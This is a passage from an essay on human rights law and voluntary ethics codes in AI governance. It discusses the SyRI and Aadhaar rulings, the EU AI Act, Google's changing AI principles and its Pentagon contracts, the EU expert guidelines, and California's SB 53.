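The Dutch and Indian judges agreed on the test and on the legitimacy of the government's aim, but differed on how to treat facts that only the government knew. The Dutch State would not show how its model worked, and the court in The Hague held this against it. The judges in Delhi heard a long presentation on Aadhaar from the head of the identity authority, and the majority largely believed his figures. Alston's Ugandan brief was therefore right to focus on what the government must prove. If it must prove that few people are excluded and that those people have a workable alternative, an official accuracy rate will not be enough.

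The systems also differed in how much data they collected and how many people relied on them. SyRI gathered 17 kinds of data about people who were not suspected of anything, but only for a handful of projects, and the Dutch state could stop using it without interrupting any payments. Aadhaar collected less about each person, but hundreds of millions of people had come to receive benefits through it. Judges are understandably reluctant to shut down a system like that, which gives governments a reason to put one into wide use before courts rule on whether it is legal.

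These outcomes fit poorly with Alston's suggestion that human rights have settled meanings, because a lawyer who knew every treaty and precedent could not have predicted them from the law alone. But both governments had to defend their systems in public before people who could overrule them, which an ethics code would not have required, and both lost something.

### How far binding law reaches companies

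The defendants in all three cases were public authorities. A private foundation processed SyRI's data, but the claimants sued the State. The Indian judgment limited companies only by removing a power that parliament had given them. Two newer instruments come closer to the legal duty on companies that Alston wanted.

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must apply its principles, which include transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A vendor that runs a benefits system for a ministry would be covered. For other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The result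 could be a strict statute or something close to the voluntary guidance that Alston attacked.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, more than a dozen governments had signed it, but it was not yet in force. A conference of the parties will monitor how states carry it out. The treaty creates no court of its own, so someone whose benefit has stopped will still have to rely on national law or the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

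The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly. Article 27 requires certain users of high-risk AI systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use one. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if that harm occurs. They must then report the results to the national supervisory authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027.

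The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a company that only sells software to a welfare ministry does not have to do the assessment, although it has other obligations under the Act. The Act also has a gap, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If SyRI really was the simple decision tree that the State described, Article 27 might not cover a successor built the same way, whereas Article 8 of the European Convention applied regardless of the technology.

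### Three doubts about human rights law

Anna Su, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, favours using human rights law to govern AI but thinks its advocates expect too much of it. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), she collects three criticisms.

One objection is that the law is ineffective. Su points out that international bodies can do little beyond stigmatising a violator, and that going to court is no remedy in countries where legal protection is illusory. The cases support this. The Dutch claimants had a judgment within two years of suing, while the Ugandans have waited more than twice as long. Some of the successes also owe little to human rights. Su cites a lawsuit that stopped Arkansas from using an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care, but the claimants won because the state had not given proper public notice of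 the change, an ordinary rule of administrative law. Human rights law seems to work best where courts are strong, which is a serious limitation for a UN expert on poverty.

Critics also say that human rights law protects individuals without changing the structures around them. Su worries that a lawsuit about privacy or access to benefits can distract people from the economic policies that produced the digital welfare state. The Dutch judgment disabled a statute, which went beyond compensating one person, but the judges treated the case as one about data. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Dutch SyRI Case* observes that it could also have been about social security and the stigmatisation of people on benefits, which is how Alston tried to present it. At the hearing, the judges asked why the state used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, but they did not rule on whether its answer was good enough. The ruling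 also did not cover the Dutch tax authority's separate methods, under which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. That scandal brought down the government in January 2021, after parliamentary inquiries and years of work by journalists and lawyers.

Su's last concern is that companies and governments can co-opt human rights by turning them into a set of forms to fill in. Her example is Nevsun, a Canadian mining company with a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles. In 2015 an outside auditor assessed its mine in Eritrea and called the risk of child labour "remote". Eritrean workers meanwhile sued the company in Canada, alleging forced labour and torture, and in 2020 the Canadian Supreme Court allowed their case to proceed. Nevsun settled, so no court decided whether customary human rights law binds a company directly.

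The AI Act's assessment is open to the same abuse, because the organisation that wants to use the system writes it. In the Dutch case, the State told the court that officials had already assessed SyRI's effect on privacy when they drafted the legislation. The judges replied that this assessment predated the EU's current data protection rules and that the State had not explained why it did not assess each project. They wanted someone independent to check the agencies' reasoning before any data was shared. That would be a good safeguard against this abuse, but Article 27 of the Act does not require it.

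## Company and government ethics codes, their critics and their defenders

Alston listed seven ethics codes in 2019 but did not examine any of them closely. Two now have enough history to test his complaint. Google's AI principles fit it well, because the company wrote them after a staff revolt in 2018 and later deleted the promises that were easiest to hold it to. The guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019 fit it less well because, although industry members weakened them, much of their content and some of what those members removed are now in EU law.

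### Google's AI principles

Google's principles came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the company to pull out, and some resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and published its principles in June.

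Most of the text consists of seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, which are too general for anyone to prove a breach. The more useful part is a list of things that Google said it would not build:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms"
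- technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The pledge on weapons was clear enough for an outsider to tell whether Google had kept it. The last two promises used standards from international law, but Google still decided what those standards meant.

It is hard to find a project that Google's AI principles stopped. Google gave up Project Maven before the principles existed, because its staff objected. Amnesty International points out that the principles did not prevent Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and that protests by employees and human rights groups seem to have deterred Google.

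In March 2019 Google set up an outside council of eight people to advise it on problems such as face recognition and biased algorithms. The council had no power to enforce its advice. Within a week, TIME reports, one member had declined to serve and staff were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose views on transgender people many employees found unacceptable. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, saying in a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council could not "function as we wanted".

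In February 2025, Google dropped its list of things it would not build and replaced its principles with three broad tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. Google's *Responsible AI* explains that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that other bodies now published frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. The company still promised to "stay consistent with" human rights. The new wording is broader than the old because it covers all of Google's work on AI, but it no longer rules out any particular product. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

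A former employee has tried to enforce the old version of Google's principles through a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The whistleblower alleges that Google helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage in 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post. International Business Times UK describes the legal theory as being that Google violated securities rules by ignoring principles it had published. The allegation is unproven, but the complaint is a clever way to give a voluntary code some legal weight. Even if it succeeds, it will do so under laws meant to protect Google's investors rather than the people in the footage.

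A dispute much like the one in 2018 ended differently in the spring of 2026, when Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, according to legal experts, this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Around a thousand people eventually signed an open letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had left workers with less leverage.

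Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over the military contracts. She had joined to work on electricity grids, she said in an interview for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She also told the BBC that her employment contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google answered that it checks military contracts for compliance with its AI principles, according to the BBC report reposted as Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), but those principles no longer exclude weapons. Only employees had ever enforced the code, and by 2026 they had little bargaining power and could no longer appeal to the old text.

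### The European Union guidelines

The European guidelines had a public mandate and many more authors. The Commission appointed 52 experts, who worked on the text for nine months. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. Including lobbying associations brings the count to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their proposals covered autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. By Metzinger's account, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. In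 the final version, the group instead asked developers to weigh tensions between principles and document their compromises. In slides for the European Parliament about three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) objected that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

Metzinger was a disappointed participant, but others support his account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, said that the head of Digitaleurope, an industry association, had got the red lines removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019). Academics also pushed for a deletion. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it kept a section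 Metzinger wanted on long-term risks such as superintelligent or conscious machines.

Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. In extracts published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but said the United States and China had nothing comparable. The guidelines were also more concrete than most codes. Under them, for example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive influence on their lives.

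Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. The guidelines had their main effect through legislation, which Metzinger did not expect at first. In 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its white paper on AI. But the preamble of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, cites the guidelines, and several of their requirements, including human oversight, data governance, transparency and technical robustness, became legal duties for high-risk systems.

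Three of Metzinger's four red lines also came back in some form:

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people by face recognition | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI that conceals what it is | Requires providers to make clear that a person is dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
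| Autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act does not cover military uses |

Regulators can fine a company that breaks one of the bans up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The drafters had taken the red lines out of the guidelines, so the guidelines don't deserve credit for the bans. In a separate policy paper in June 2019, the same expert group did recommend a ban on mass scoring, and legislators decided on the other bans. The guidelines deserve more credit for the duties on high-risk systems.

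### Critics of ethics-washing

Metzinger put the ethics-washing charge most bluntly. Times Higher Education quotes him as saying that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay or avoid regulation. There is some evidence of delay, because the expert group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the ethics guidelines on time. But it delivered its recommendations on legislation the following June, so the delay lasted only months.

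Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, made a similar complaint in Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, but he also explained how to do better. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* lists his six minimum criteria for an ethics framework:

1. Outsiders with a stake in the matter take part early and regularly.
2. Someone independent oversees it.
3. The organisation is open about how and why it makes decisions.
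4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those and not others.
5. Ethics does not replace fundamental rights or human rights.
6. The organisation explains how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict.

Google's principles fail most of these criteria. Its outside council lasted nine days, nobody independent oversees the principles, and the list of standards was not stable. The European guidelines do better on participation and on their relation to law, but they lack independent oversight, and readers could not tell from the text why the red lines had disappeared. Wagner told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that he wanted people either to "do human rights and governance" or to take ethics seriously, but Alston did not offer the second option.

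Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, whom Alston cited for his list of faults, want AI ethics to take its standards from human rights. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, they propose that developers consider rights from the start, test systems against those rights and keep evidence of what they did, while an independent body investigates and imposes sanctions. Their proposal specifies much of what Alston left vague about enforcement. But they treat human rights as the best available ethical standards, whereas he tends to present ethics and human rights as competing approaches.

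In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the employees whom Silicon Valley companies put in charge of ethics. Their colleagues tend to believe that clever engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that most problems have a technical solution, and that ethics must not get in the way of profit. Even a sincere ethics employee can easily end up producing checklists. Unlike Alston's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. It also leaves a role for ethics, because companies could give these employees more authority. Metcalf didn't think Google had done this with its council. He told MIT Technology Review that appointing James for the sake of "viewpoint diversity" showed how little the company had considered what just governance of technology requires.

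Amnesty International's position is closest to Alston's. Amnesty and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, which representatives of technology companies helped draft but would not endorse publicly. Some told Amnesty that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". This is a second-hand report from a campaigning organisation, but if accurate, it is better evidence for Alston's suspicion than anything he cited himself. Amnesty still considers ethical guidelines useful when they go beyond what human rights already require, but it objects to companies using them to set a lower standard.

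### The defence of ethics

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, agrees that companies misuse ethics, but argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that their critics now make a related mistake by equating moral philosophy with corporate ethics boards. She attributes this "ethics bashing" to three misunderstandings: critics see ethics as a public relations exercise, assume that it competes with politics and organising, and dismiss philosophy as too remote from practical problems. For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way of examining any institution, including companies that set up ethics boards and the law that might replace those boards.

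Alston can mostly escape this objection, as he could Canca's, because he was criticizing ethics codes. But it does apply to his reported complaint in Zurich about endless philosophical discussion, which is the third misunderstanding Bietti describes. He also needs moral philosophy himself. In the United States he came close to saying that states should protect the poor even where no treaty binds them, which is a moral claim before it is a legal one.

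Gijs van Maanen gives a less comfortable answer to Bietti in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022). He suggests that conventional ethics may be partly responsible for its own weakness, because it concentrates on principles, dilemmas and theory. If he is right, companies did not have to distort ethics much to make it harmless, since a list of abstract principles was already convenient for them.

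Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford when he served in the European expert group, defends ethics as a guide to what people should do beyond obeying the law. He distinguishes "hard" ethics, which helps a society decide what its laws should be, from "soft" ethics, which applies once good laws are in place and guides a company's choice among its legal options. Soft ethics presupposes respect for human rights, so he does not offer it as a substitute for them. Floridi shares some of Alston's suspicions, having also warned against what he called ethics lobbying, the use of ethics to delay legislation.

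Google's agreement with the Pentagon supports Floridi's argument. It allows use for "any lawful purpose", which makes the law the only firm limit, and critics object because American law permits so much. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. Google's 2018 pledge referred to international norms and could have ruled this out. Human rights law would be little help to an American whose data was used this way, because when the United States ratified the covenant that protects privacy, it declared that the covenant's provisions do not by themselves give people claims in American courts.

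The same example shows the problem with relying on soft ethics. Google's pledge was stricter than the law, and the company deleted it when it became inconvenient. Floridi's distinction works best where good laws exist and companies only have to decide how much further to go, but Alston was writing about places where governments had not passed those laws.

Defenders also say that codes are faster than legislation. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?*, the European experts gave speed as a reason for starting with ethics and said that their guidelines were not a substitute for regulation. They were right about speed, since they needed only nine months and the EU took until 2024 to pass the AI Act. But existing human rights law needs no new legislation, and the Dutch judges in the SyRI case relied on a convention from 1950.

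Chatham House took a middle position in 2023. It wants ethics to complement human rights law, and warns against treating human rights as one ethical value among many. It compares the popularity of AI ethics with support for human rights in the 1940s, when almost everyone approved of the idea but few agreed on what it meant. Governments needed years of negotiation to agree on texts, and Chatham House sees no evidence that agreeing on AI ethics from scratch would be easier. This is a good argument for starting from human rights, but it is less useful for questions the texts don't settle, where Canca thought moral philosophy was needed.

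Human rights law is also less strict than some of its supporters expect. Chatham House says the law does not require a ban on face recognition if the technology is properly constrained and used for good safety or security reasons. Metzinger wanted automatic face recognition banned, and he objected to the guidelines because they made everything a matter of trade-offs. Proportionality in human rights law also involves trade-offs, so a human rights lawyer in his place might have accepted the compromise he disliked, although she would have wanted a court to supervise it.

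### Voluntary codes and binding law in 2026

Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made a demand similar to Alston's at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In an interview with Sharma (*UN rights chief*, 2026), he said companies should assess AI's effects on human rights when they design, release and market it. He found that developers often had a "very superficial knowledge" of fundamental principles, and he compared AI with medicines, which companies test at length before sale. Medicines face a stricter check than the one he proposed for AI, because a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, whereas a company that assesses its own AI can approve it itself unless a law prevents it.

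OpenAI's Model Spec is a newer type of voluntary code. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, while Google's principles were about what Google would build. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI can train its models to follow the Spec, so it may well affect a product more directly than Google's principles did. But OpenAI sets the limits and can change them, and the Spec does not give people harmed by a model a right to compensation.

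California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, goes some way towards making companies follow their published safety commitments. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its framework, fails to publish it or makes misleading statements about it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

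SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, and a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a similar law had covered Google's AI principles, Google could still have dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, but the state could have sued over a breach in 2024. SB 53 is almost the reverse of the UN Guiding Principles, because it imposes penalties but largely lets companies decide what to promise.

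The law also covers little of what concerned Alston. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law is unlikely to restrict how the Pentagon uses Gemini. It also wouldn't help a woman whose benefits stop because software has wrongly marked her as a fraud, since her loss is far too small to count and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.
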